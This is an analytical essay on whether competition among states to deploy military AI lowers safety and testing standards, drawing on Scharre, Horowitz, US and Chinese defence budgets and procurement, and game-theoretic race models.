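# The race to deploy military AI and its effect on safety and reliability standards

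## Military AI, arms races and races to the bottom

Military AI is any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, from logistics and intelligence analysis to target selection and weapons. Many states are adopting it quickly, and their leaders often justify the speed by pointing to rivals who are doing the same. Journalists, officials and critics commonly call this an "AI arms race". The fear is that an armed force worried about falling behind will deploy a system before testing it properly, that its rivals will respond by cutting their own tests, and that all of them will end up with less dependable systems than any of them wanted. This causal claim may be wrong, and judging it requires care with terms, because "arms race", "safe" and "reliable" have stricter meanings than in everyday use.

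### Three kinds of military AI

A decision-support system is software that sorts information for a human decision-maker or recommends actions, such as which targets to strike. The US armed forces' Maven Smart System combines imagery and other intelligence on one display and marks possible targets for its operators. The US defence budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes money for Maven, according to MeriTalk, a government-technology news outlet. Israel's military has also relied on AI to identify and locate targets for air strikes in Gaza, Peter Quaranto wrote in 2026 for the Kroc Institute, a peace-research centre at the University of Notre Dame.

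Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action. Some of these weapons are decades old. The air and missile defences of a US Navy warship, for example, have an automated mode. After the crew switches it on, the system detects and shoots down incoming missiles by itself, because several may arrive from different directions faster than people can react. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, gave this example in a 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He added that people still remotely controlled most of the drones over Ukraine.

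General-purpose language models are the newest kind of military AI. A single model can summarise intelligence reports, draft plans or write code. An agent is a language model with software tools and permission to carry out a multi-step task on its own. US forces have used Anthropic's model Claude. By March 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) were in dispute over who decides how the military uses AI. Scharre discussed the dispute in *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), an episode of the podcast *Derisky Business*.

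### Reliability and safety

Reliability is the probability that a system does its intended job, under stated conditions, for a stated time. A system is safe if it carries an acceptably low risk of unintended harm, such as killing civilians, firing on its own side or setting off an escalation. An unreliable system can still be safe. For example, a missile that never leaves its launcher fails at its job but poses little risk to bystanders.

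Software that passes a reliability test can still raise mostly false alarms in the field. Suppose an army has software that recognises tanks in drone video. In a test on 500 clips of tanks and 500 of civilian vehicles, it classifies 98 percent of each group correctly. The army then uses it on a main road where only 100 of 10,000 vehicles are tanks. The software flags 98 of the tanks, but it also flags 2 percent of the 9,900 civilian vehicles, or 198. About two thirds of its flags are now on civilian vehicles, although the software has not changed.

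This example is optimistic because it assumes that the 98 percent figure holds on a real road, where the software will encounter snow, farm machinery and tanks disguised as something else. AI systems often perform badly in situations unlike their training data, as Scharre told Rodriguez, and for some military events, such as a surprise attack, nobody has representative data. How much harm a mistake causes depends on what happens after the software flags something. An autonomous weapon may fire on it, while a decision-support system passes the flag to an operator, who may catch the mistake or may miss it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

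Militaries look for such problems through test and evaluation, the trials and analysis they use to judge whether a system works and is safe to use. In the tank example, the laboratory result was correct but did not show whether the system would work in the field. The army lacked operational testing, in which ordinary users try the system in conditions close to combat, usually under the direction of someone other than the developer.

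### Security dilemmas and races to the bottom

In an arms race, two or more rival states expand their militaries abnormally fast in response to one another. The usual examples are the British and German navies before the First World War and the nuclear arsenals of the Cold War.

A security dilemma, a much more common situation, arises when steps that one state takes for its own security make others less secure, and they respond. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, took the idea from the political scientist Robert Jervis and added a caution from another political scientist, Charles Glaser, that making a rival less secure is not bad in itself, since it may deter an attack. The harm comes from the rival's response, which can leave both sides where they started or worse off. Scharre worried mainly that if one side lets machines make decisions faster, even if they decide badly,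 the other may feel forced to do the same. Both sides would then have less control over a war, and neither would gain a lasting advantage.

In a race to the bottom, each competitor lowers its safety standard because it fears losing to others who lower theirs. An arms race can be measured in money or weapons, while a race to the bottom can be seen in the standard a system has to meet before fielding (delivery to the forces that will use it).

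Competition lowers safety standards for military AI only if several conditions hold together. One is that safety work must take time or reduce performance, since otherwise skipping it would give no advantage. Safety work on AI does take time, partly because some of the tests have yet to be invented. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, warned in 2017 that the usual engineering methods for verifying software might not work on deep neural networks, the technique behind most current AI.

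A race to the bottom also requires that the gain from speed depend on being ahead of rivals. A navy that wants a mine-hunting drone only because mines are dangerous will weigh the delay from more testing against the benefit, and it need not change its decision when another navy moves faster. If the drone's value lies in having it before an opponent does, each side's shortcuts give the other a reason to take them too.

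Finally, a race to the bottom requires that part of the harm from accidents fall on others, or that the people deciding underestimate it. An armed force that suffered all the harm from its accidents, and knew how great that harm was, might still take more risk under pressure, but it would stop taking shortcuts when the next one would do it more harm than the lead was worth.

Military AI meets this last condition only in part. Soldiers are often the first victims of their own faulty equipment, and Scharre thinks militaries have strong institutional reasons to want robust systems. They often accept bulkier or heavier equipment than a commercial buyer would in exchange for robustness. But civilians and foreign states bear much of the harm from a mistaken strike or an accidental escalation. Nobody knows the accident rate of a technology still in development, and organisations under pressure can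 persuade themselves that it is low. Militaries also tolerate more accidents than most civilian employers would. Between 2006 and 2020, more than 5,000 US service members died in accidents unrelated to war, and accidents of all sorts caused nearly 32 percent of deaths in the US forces.

### Whether there is an AI arms race

Scharre's 2021 article argued that the competition in military AI is real and dangerous but is not an arms race. Heather Roff had objected in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2019 that the arms-race frame misrepresents what countries are doing. Scharre agreed, arguing in part that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a missile, and that most private investment in it has nothing to do with weapons.

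The rest of the case concerns military spending. Scharre used a test from Michael Wallace, whose 1979 article on arms races also made a disputed claim about how often they end in war. Wallace defined an arms race as abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more states at the same time. The growth must come from the rivalry rather than domestic causes, and the rivals must have roughly comparable capabilities and closely interdependent foreign and defence policies. By Wallace's figures, military spending historically grew by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10 percent, and sometimes by as much as 20 to 25 percent.

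Scharre thought the United States and China arguably qualified as the right sort of rivals, but spending did not meet Wallace's test, which concerns budget growth. Bloomberg Government, a research and news service, had found about $5 billion of AI-related research and development in the US defence budget for fiscal year 2020, roughly 0.7 percent of a total above $700 billion. For AI alone to raise the growth of a $700 billion budget from 5 percent to 10, AI spending would have had to rise by $35 billion in a single year, seven times the total Bloomberg Government found. AI spending was not rising by anything close to that amount.

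The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) would increase the whole defence budget by about 42 percent. Of the $1,450 billion total, the Department's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) assigned $102.5 billion, or 7 percent, to AI and autonomy: $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them, $46 billion for AI computing infrastructure and $2.9 billion for other AI projects. Funding for one small office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, according to Breaking Defense (2026). With other autonomous and remotely operated systems included, the request for drones and counter-drone technology exceeded $74 billion, which ExecutiveGov described as triple the 2026 level.

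Taken at face value, the 42 percent rise meets the American half of Wallace's test, at about four times the threshold. It implies a 2026 total of roughly $1,020 billion, so the AI and autonomy money alone equals about 10 percent of the previous year's defence budget.

The comparison is weak, partly because the categories are broader than the one Bloomberg used in 2020. The drone money includes $14.4 billion for defenses against drones and $13.5 billion for logistics, while the software that lets autonomous systems work together gets $4.5 billion. The department also describes the drone plan as a multi-year investment, so it does not compare well with a single year's spending.

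More important, Congress has not provided the money and probably will not. All $102.5 billion is in a one-time package that needs its own act of Congress, passed through the reconciliation procedure. *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* (McDougall, 2026) reported that the act was unlikely to pass after the November 2026 elections. Later that month, Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, thought that Congress had run out of time for it and that the final total would be closer to $1 trillion, which would mean no growth (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*).

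The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1,072.7 billion, about 5 percent more than the 2026 total before adjusting for inflation, though the comparison is rough because the bill leaves out military construction. The committee objects to one-time money on principle. One of its reasons is that the department had committed only half of the previous one-time package nearly a year after Congress passed it. This matters for Wallace's test, which counts outlays, or money actually spent.

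So total US spending will probably stay near Wallace's normal range, but the allocation within that total is changing. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027* lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, a small fraction of the request, yet it includes an extra $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group, more than thirteen times what the group received in 2026. The department could shift further toward autonomous weapons without any new money. *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, raised the possibility of giving up some expensive traditional weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones. Wallace's test would miss such a shift because total spending would not change.

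American spending figures alone cannot show whether there is an arms race, because that also depends on what rivals spend, and China publishes no comparable breakdown of its military spending on AI. Rivalry is also not the only American motive. The department presents part of the drone funding as a way to build up domestic industry.

Some writers still call the competition an arms race. Quaranto, in the Kroc Institute article, argues that the United States, China and others are actively racing to develop AI-powered military systems and that this contributes to record military spending. Quaranto uses the term more loosely than Scharre, with no threshold for growth. Much of their disagreement is about the word, and both expect the competition to do harm.

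Scharre held to the 2021 view in the late-2025 interview published by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Scharre said that AI made up about 1 percent of the US defence budget and so was "not even a priority", whatever senior officials claimed. Scharre preferred the term "adoption competition". American AI laboratories might lead Chinese ones by six to twelve months, Scharre argued, but that lead is worth nothing if the US military runs five or ten years behind the laboratories. The advantage goes to whichever armed force learns to use the technology well. The 1 percent figure predates the 2027 request and no longer describes what the department wants to spend, but the argument about adoption does not depend on the budget. It places the contest between the development of a working model and the delivery of a system to soldiers, which is the stage where testing happens.

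### Cutting corners without an arms race

A race to the bottom can therefore begin without an arms race in Wallace's sense. Commanders and ministers field systems early because of what they believe about a rival, and they can do so even if the belief is false and neither side's budget is growing. Spending figures are also a poor way to detect the problem, because skipping tests, unlike building more weapons, saves money.

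Even a little pressure can lead a military programme to skip safety tests, as happened with the V-22 Osprey, a US military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Scharre, drawing on a government investigation, recounts that schedule pressure led the programme to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. The same condition later caused a crash that killed 19 service members in April 2000. The programme's manager admitted that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. A slow bureaucracy does not prevent rushed testing either. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from first conception to first operational deployment, yet the US Department of Defense put it into production before its first test flight.

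Scharre uses these cases to show that militaries can be hasty without an arms race. This makes the race-to-the-bottom claim harder to prove, because only haste in response to a rival is evidence for it. An armed force that fields a poorly tested AI system may instead be reacting to a budget deadline, an impatient minister or a war already under way.

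## Why militaries hurry to adopt AI

A race to the bottom requires an advantage that depends on being ahead of rivals, and only some of the reasons for adopting AI quickly involve such an advantage. Most armed forces also have other reasons, so it is hard to tell whether their haste is a sign of such a race.

### What armed forces gain from AI

Faster decision-making is the most competitive of the gains from AI, because its value depends on being faster than the enemy. A commander who notices, decides and acts sooner leaves the enemy reacting to a situation that has already changed. If both sides cut their planning time from six hours to two, neither gains an advantage. American officers call this decision cycle the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a term from the Air Force colonel John Boyd. The US and Chinese militaries are both trying to shorten theirs with AI, as Probasco, Bresnick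 and McFaul wrote in *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), a study of Chinese procurement documents.

*An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"* (Axios, 2021) reports that Robert Work, the US deputy defence secretary from 2014 to 2017, liked to cite a Pentagon war game in which less experienced officers with AI assistance beat veterans without it. The result is suggestive, but a single game cannot show whether the AI's advice was better or just faster, and the players faced no real consequences for bad decisions.

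AI could also make large numbers of cheap weapons useful again. Since the Second World War, rich militaries have bought fewer but better ships and aircraft. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that swarms of inexpensive, networked drones, coordinated by AI, might overwhelm these smaller fleets. Large swarms would be hard to staff if every drone needed its own pilot. Probasco and colleagues found a Chinese request for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once, at distances of over 200 miles.

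AI appeals to militaries partly because it could reduce the number of people they need. Horowitz expected it to attract wealthy countries with small populations, which can afford machines but struggle to recruit soldiers. Mick Ryan, a general who then commanded Australia's Defence College, argued that AI and robotics together could make up for a small population. Democracies would gain because fewer of their soldiers would be at risk, and autocracies because they would have to rely on fewer people they do not trust. These motives don't depend on a rival's progress, since Australia, for example, would be short of recruits even if no other country had military AI.

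Militaries also want AI because satellites, drones and sonar produce far more data than analysts can look at. The United States started Project Maven to analyze drone video with software. The Chinese military has asked suppliers for software that combines radar, photographs and video to find targets, and for software that detects submarines in sonar recordings. Such tools help overworked analysts regardless of the enemy's capabilities, although finding targets sooner also intensifies the competition over speed.

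The last incentive is jamming, which the war in Ukraine has made familiar. An enemy can stop a remotely controlled drone by jamming its radio link, but a drone that recognises its target and steers itself can carry on. Stokes (2024) told a US congressional commission that Chinese doctrine targets such weak points, including an opponent's satellite and radio links. The Chinese military has also asked for algorithms to resist jamming of its own signals. Each side's jamming therefore gives the other a reason to build weapons that work without a radio link. Operators cannot call off a mistaken attack without that link, so these weapons need more testing than the ones they replace.

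### A rival whose machines decide faster

On 2 May 2016, while still in office, Work spoke at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. He asked what the United States would do if its machines only helped people to decide, while its competitors used "Terminators", named after the film's killer robots, that made decisions faster, "even if they're bad". Scharre quotes the question in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* and calls it a classic security dilemma.

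Suppose two rival fleets both require an officer to approve each missile launch. Approval takes twenty seconds, and the officers identify a radar contact correctly 95 times in 100. One fleet, afraid of a surprise attack, lets its software fire without approval. The software takes two seconds and is right 85 times in 100. If the fleets meet, the automated one will nearly always fire first, so the other can expect to lose ships even though its officers identify contacts more accurately. It therefore automates too. Now neither fleet fires sooner than the other, and each misidentifies 15 contacts in 100, three times as many as before. Some of those contacts will be fishing boats, airliners, or the ships of a country that was not yet at war.

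The numbers are illustrative, but the argument holds only if firing first is worth more than firing at the right target. This is often true for a warship with a missile seconds away, which is why ships' defences already have an automatic mode. In most military decisions, speed is not worth more than accuracy. A general who chooses next week's targets quickly but badly wastes ammunition and may warn the enemy. Scharre thinks the best decisions come from people and machines together, so a bad but fast machine has an advantage only where a person would take too long.

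Machines that decide quickly but badly were plausible in 2016. That August, General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking US officer, said that a fully robotic system able to decide whether to harm an adversary was "here", though "not terribly good". Scharre placed the remark alongside Work's question in *The Terminator Dilemma*.

A government can also respond to military AI that its rival does not have. It can watch a shipyard build an aircraft carrier, but it cannot watch an algorithm being developed in the same way. An autonomous version of the Reaper, an American armed drone flown by a pilot on the ground, would look the same from outside because only the software would differ. Horowitz expected governments that could not measure a rival's progress to assume the worst.

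Defensive intentions do little to slow the race to adopt AI. In Eliason's *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (2017), Work described the American technology drive as an effort to restore deterrence. On another occasion he pointed to heavy Chinese investment, as Inverse reported in *The Pentagon Is Worried About Killer Robots From China and Russia*. A planner in Beijing could read both remarks as reasons to spend more. Similarly, fear of French research helped lead Germany to develop poison gas in the First World War, which caused more suffering on both sides without giving either much military advantage.

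Scharre also compares the problem with stock markets, where automated trades made in milliseconds have contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers", rules that halt trading when prices move too quickly. Rival militaries have no regulator, so they would have to agree on any such halt themselves.

### Being first and being able to use it

Military history offers some evidence that a country can wait for others to adopt a technology first without losing much. Horowitz's "adoption capacity" theory holds that the effect of a military innovation depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. The organisational change often matters more. Britain's Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but because it was the best in the world at using battleships, it at first wanted the aircraft mainly as spotters for them. The American and Japanese navies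 had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield. The Soviet Union tried for decades to copy carrier warfare and failed. Similarly, all of Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph by the middle of the nineteenth century, but Prussia was the first to work out how to combine them to move armies quickly.

Being first helps most when others cannot copy. Horowitz described two possibilities for military AI. If it grows out of commercial products, it will spread fast and a lead will not last. If the decisive uses are ones with no civilian counterpart, such as coordinating a whole battle at machine speed, they will be harder to imitate and the first military to have them may keep an advantage. Language models already fit the commercial case fairly well. US forces have used a model sold by a private company, and the Chinese military is looking for AI from firms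 outside its traditional arms industry. It is still unclear whether battle-management software will be hard to copy.

Horowitz recognised that governments feel pressure to hurry whether copying is slow or quick. When it is slow, they fear a lead they cannot close, and when it is quick, they feel they must race to keep up. But the theory supports Scharre's view that militaries are competing to adopt AI more than to invent it. Horowitz thought leading militaries would need specialists, including people who can check that AI is reliable, so on this view testing is part of the capacity to adopt. There is also a fair argument for adopting early, because organisations learn by using things, and a force that starts with limited trials will learn sooner than one that waits for a finished product. That argument supports early trials but does not justify sending an untested system into combat.

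The reassurance from history may not extend to much more capable AI. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of AI laboratories expect models to keep improving predictably with more data and computing power. If they are right, AI that surpasses people in every field could arrive within three to five years and would transform geopolitics. Horowitz doubted that any country would gain a lead so large and sudden that others could not follow. The history of aircraft carriers and railways cannot settle this disagreement, because neither technology could reorganise a navy or an army by itself, and a sufficiently capable AI might.

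Specialists disagree about whether a faster race would be more dangerous. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents opposing views on the race to build AI that could match people at most tasks. Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is the long period of uncertainty before such AI arrives, so a quicker and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that fierce competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open as well as fast, but rivals who fear one another have little reason to reveal what they have.

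### China's "intelligentized" warfare

The Chinese government divides the modernisation of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) into three overlapping stages: "mechanization" (modern vehicles and weapons), "informatization" (networks and data) and "intelligentization" (AI and related technologies). In its 2019 defence white paper, China described intelligentized warfare as "on the horizon", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"*. In October 2022 Xi Jinping called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". In its national plan for 2026 to 2030, adopted in March 2026, China promises to "fast-track" unmanned and intelligent forces and the means to counter them (EUCLERA's translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*).

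Part of the appeal for China is the chance to overtake the United States. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reports that Liu Guozhi, a PLA lieutenant general, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to do so. However, Wang Ronghui, a scholar formerly associated with a PLA engineering academy, argues that machines make fighting more efficient but that people supply the initiative and creativity needed to win. Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026) presents this argument as part of a continuing debate inside the PLA.

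Procurement documents are better evidence than slogans because they show what the PLA wants to buy. Probasco and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected more than 9,000 public requests related to AI from 2023 and 2024. Many were for technology to offset particular American strengths, with considerable attention to finding ships and submarines. The PLA also wanted software to support commanders' decisions, partly, the researchers think, because it does not trust its own officers' judgement. That distrust would be a motive for automation even without military competition from the United States.

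Many of the requests allowed only three to six months for delivery, but most involved small sums, none was for a major weapon, and many were probably for prototypes. A short deadline for a prototype is weak evidence of how long the PLA tests a system before fielding it. The documents also show only what the PLA publicly requested. Bresnick adds in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that it is unclear whether the PLA has enough technically skilled people, and that its centralised command may make it harder to use AI for decisions.

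Probasco and colleagues conclude that China's speed should push US leaders to reform procurement and experiment faster, though they also want adoption to be responsible. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* reports that defence secretary Pete Hegseth's memo for the January 2026 US strategy describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, come closest to claiming that there is a race to the bottom. They argue that rivals' plans for intelligentized warfare press US forces to accelerate, and that this pressure can leave less tolerance for deep evaluation. This is their judgement, and they cite no case in which it happened.

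In *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), Beijing's State Council Information Office instead blames the arms race on "a certain country" that seeks "absolute strategic superiority". In March 2026, ten years after Work's question, defence ministry spokesperson Jiang Bin also invoked *The Terminator*, warning that unrestricted military AI could bring about the world shown in the film. Jiang was responding to reports of American operations, according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*.

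Both accusations came up in one exchange that same month, when a journalist asked about reports that the Pentagon wanted AI tools to search Chinese power grids for weaknesses. Someone familiar with the Pentagon's thinking had called this "a response to what's coming out of China and the lack of guardrails". In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), the spokesperson Mao Ning answered that the United States had long been the leading source of instability in cyberspace. Such statements are easy to make, and each government would probably blame the other whatever its real reasons, so the Chinese requests for ways to find submarines are firmer evidence of rivalry.

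Russian President Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. By 2018, according to reports that Horowitz collected, Russia was designing autonomous vehicles to guard its missile bases and an autonomous submarine that could carry nuclear weapons. The robotic tanks it was deploying still had remote human operators. A US national commission on AI later predicted that Russia and China would probably field systems with less rigorous testing than American ones. The commission recommended better American testing and an effort to persuade both countries that unsafe systems could start a war by accident, though a belief that rivals test less could easily become an excuse for lowering standards.

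### Pressure from inside

Another domestic pressure to hurry, besides funding deadlines like the V-22's, is frustration with slow procurement in both the United States and China. Emil Michael has complained that the US department made too little use of AI in the past. According to Al Majalla, Microsoft needed 18 months to put one version of ChatGPT on the government's secure cloud. The department designed its Replicator drone programme to bypass the usual contracting cycle and buy ready products from start-ups. China's new plan includes "green channels" to bring civilian technology into the PLA faster, which Tang, in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, reads as a sign that years of earlier reform had not worked.

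Suppliers gain from urgency too. John Allen, a retired general, and Amir Husain, the chief executive of an AI company, wrote one of the early American articles on "hyperwar", meaning combat too fast for people to direct. They also argued that the United States must do more to stay ahead in AI. They may well have been right, but a company that sells AI does better when governments believe this. Officials who profit from a contract have little reason to check whether the product works, and some Chinese officials have used arms contracts for private gain, according to the Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026).

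Career interests can speed up or slow down the adoption of military AI. Officials who have promised quick results will be reluctant to call the technology unready, and Scharre suspects that this keeps American policymakers quiet about its risks. But fighter pilots dominate the US Air Force, and Horowitz found it hesitant about aircraft without pilots. The US Navy chose a drone that refuels crewed jets over an advanced armed one.

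One way to separate the effect of rivalry from these domestic pressures is to ask what would happen to a programme's schedule if the rival stopped competing. The V-22's schedule would have stayed the same, while a Chinese project to find American submarines would lose much of its purpose. Most programmes fall somewhere between these two. Officials who are tired of their own bureaucracy can cite a foreign threat to make it act, so even a memo full of references to China may reflect a dispute within the Pentagon more than rivalry with China.

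### Reasons to want weapons that work

Soldiers who do not trust a weapon leave it behind if they can. Horowitz expected operators to use AI only where it was at least as effective or reliable as their existing equipment. Militaries are especially likely to learn from friendly fire. If an air-defence system shoots down an aircraft from its own side, the force loses the aircraft and perhaps its crew, and other pilots will not want to fly near the system while it is switched on.

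Work held this view while also fearing faster rivals. In 2017 he defended the Pentagon's cautious operational testing, which many people deride as an obstacle to innovation, because it convinces a force that its machines will behave "reliably and repeatedly". He also said that the United States would not design weapons that decide what to hit (Breaking Defense, 2017). His refusal to leave such decisions to a future, more general AI applied only "at this time", which fits the question he had asked the year before.

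Political leaders have a further reason for caution, since a weapon that acts unpredictably may start or widen a war they do not want. The military part of China's five-year plan puts the Communist Party's "absolute leadership" of the armed forces ahead of anything about AI. A party that insists on such control should be wary of machines that act on their own. But if it also distrusts its officers, it may choose to automate because software seems easier to control than they are.

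These incentives work best when the people who choose a system can see it fail and refuse to use it again. A platoon that picks its own drones will soon abandon a model that keeps crashing. Software that recommends targets gets much less correction, because a wrong recommendation can look right until someone investigates the strike. If headquarters has built the software into everyone's routine, a junior officer who distrusts it may also be unable to stop using it.

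Fear of defeat further weakens the case for caution. Scharre thinks militaries could manage AI safety more or less satisfactorily if they faced no competition, and that they would be most tempted to take shortcuts in wartime. A commander who expects to lose without a new weapon may reasonably accept one that fails a third of the time. In peacetime, that is a poor choice if deployment can be delayed a year for testing, unless the commander believes war will start before then.

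## Models and experiments on when competition lowers safety

A ministry that fears a faster rival still has to decide whether skipping tests would help. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to model that decision. It can show the conditions under which rivalry would lower safety, but not how ministries actually behave. In 2026, researchers also reported experiments in which people, and then language models, played simple games that modeled a race between rivals.

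### Two states and an untested weapon

Suppose two rival states have each developed an autonomous weapon. Each must either test it fully or rush it into service, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below represent how good each outcome is overall for a state.

| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 1, B gets 5 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 5, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

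If state B tests its military AI, state A gets 5 by rushing deployment and 4 by testing. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 1 by testing. Rushing is better for A whatever B does, so it "dominates" testing. The same is true for B, so both rush and get 2 each, although both would have got 4 by testing. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Neither state has misjudged anything, and trust would not help, because a state that was certain its rival would test would still rush.

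Now suppose a rushed weapon often fails in use, so a state that rushes alone gets 3 instead of 5, and nothing else changes. If B tests, A now gets 4 by testing and 3 by rushing, so it does better to test. If B rushes, A still does better to rush, because it gets 2 by rushing and 1 by testing. The game has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither state gains by changing its choice alone. In one, both states test, and in the other, both rush.

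Which outcome they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B will test, testing is worth 2.8 to A on average and rushing 2.6, so A tests. At 40 percent, the averages are 2.2 and 2.4, so A rushes. At 50 percent, the two choices are worth the same. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt or a trust game.

The two games differ only in how useful an untested weapon is to a state that has it alone. This varies by system, and the weapon is probably more useful when a state is losing a war than in peacetime. Its usefulness is also hard to know in advance, because a ministry learns how often a weapon fails by testing it. Officials who have skipped the tests may believe they are in the prisoner's dilemma when they are in the trust game.

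Outsiders have the same difficulty choosing the right game. To build test scenarios for language models, *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a model to match 604 AI risks involving several actors to six standard games. On average, each risk fitted three of the games. Anyone who argues that military AI must lead to a race to the bottom because it "is" a prisoner's dilemma has therefore assumed most of the conclusion.

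### How a close rival reduces the leader's safety

Real programmes can skip some tests and keep others. The best-known model of such partial cuts is in *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). They modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI, but they thought the model would also fit other technologies where finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each team in the model has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team does not care which team succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's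 success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the gap between them is 0.2, and *e* is 0.5. If the leader wins at safety level *s*, the laggard's expected payoff is 0.5*s*, because the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the laggard values that success at 0.5. To win, the laggard has to set its safety slightly more than 0.2 below the leader's, which gives it an expected payoff of just under *s* − 0.2. The laggard will accept second place only if 0.5*s* is at least *s* − 0.2, so *s* can be at most 0.4. The leader chooses 0.4, the safest level at which the laggard has no reason to overtake, and the risk of disaster is 60 percent.

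In general, the laggard stays behind if (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* minus the gap. Rearranging this gives the paper's formula, in which the leader's safety is the gap divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If the enmity in the example rises to 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises to 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can choose complete safety.

The teams can reach this result in steps. Both start with complete safety. The laggard cuts its precautions to just under 0.8 to win, the leader trims its own in response, and they keep undercutting each other until the leader is at 0.4 and the laggard at 0.2. The leader, which was best placed to be careful, still wins, but it runs a 60 percent risk of disaster to stay ahead.

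More competitors raise the risk when every team's capability is known, because the second-place team is likely to be closer to the leader. If capabilities are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1 and *e* is 0.5, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives an average risk of 42 percent with two teams and 67 percent with five.

These results assume that each unit of safety reduces performance by one unit. That is at best partly true for a weapon, since some of the work that makes it safer also makes it more likely to hit its target. Suppose each unit of safety reduced performance by only half a unit. The laggard in the example would then have to cut its safety by 0.4 to make up the same gap, the leader could stay competitive with a safety level of 0.8, and the risk would drop from 60 percent to 20 percent. The result therefore depends heavily on an assumption that engineers could check for a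 particular weapon. The model fits testing that only delays a weapon better than testing that leads to repairs.

Mutual restraint looks more achievable in a newer model. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines whether two states would agree to stop developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything that matters economically. Each state either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The model sets no upper limit on how bad the catastrophe could be compared with the benefit of winning.

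If the states consider catastrophe bad enough, both pause. If they worry less about it and are nearly level, both race. The model has two other cases between these extremes. One is a trust game like the second one above. In the other, the leader pauses because it expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

Much of the difference from the older model comes from the all-or-nothing choice. For Armstrong and colleagues, too, a disaster is worse than losing whenever *e* is below 1. But in their model, a team that is behind can cut its precautions slightly and accept slightly more risk, whereas a state in the newer model must accept the full 15 percent risk or none. Military programmes can usually cut precautions by degrees, as the V-22's managers did. The possible catastrophe is also smaller for most military AI than for superintelligence. The hopeful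 result might apply to software that could start a nuclear war, which both sides would have strong reasons to fear, but it is unlikely to apply to a reconnaissance drone.

### Deploying now or waiting

In these models, each side decides once. In practice, a ministry can also wait a year, learn more about its system and decide again. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), examines when states would deploy a risky technology before learning how to limit its dangers.

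In their model, two states start with different levels of knowledge, and each has some chance of learning more in every period. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but raises the risk of an accident that would hurt both states. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk. The harm to a state from losing is *e*, which again represents its enmity and is always less than the harm from a disaster.

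The dangerous player here is a laggard that is both hostile to the leader and fairly capable. It has only a crude version that it does not understand well, but if it waits, the leader may win first. If the crude version has a decent chance of success, the laggard will deploy it despite the danger. A laggard will wait if it has almost no chance of winning, since it gains little from the gamble, or if it could accept the leader's victory.

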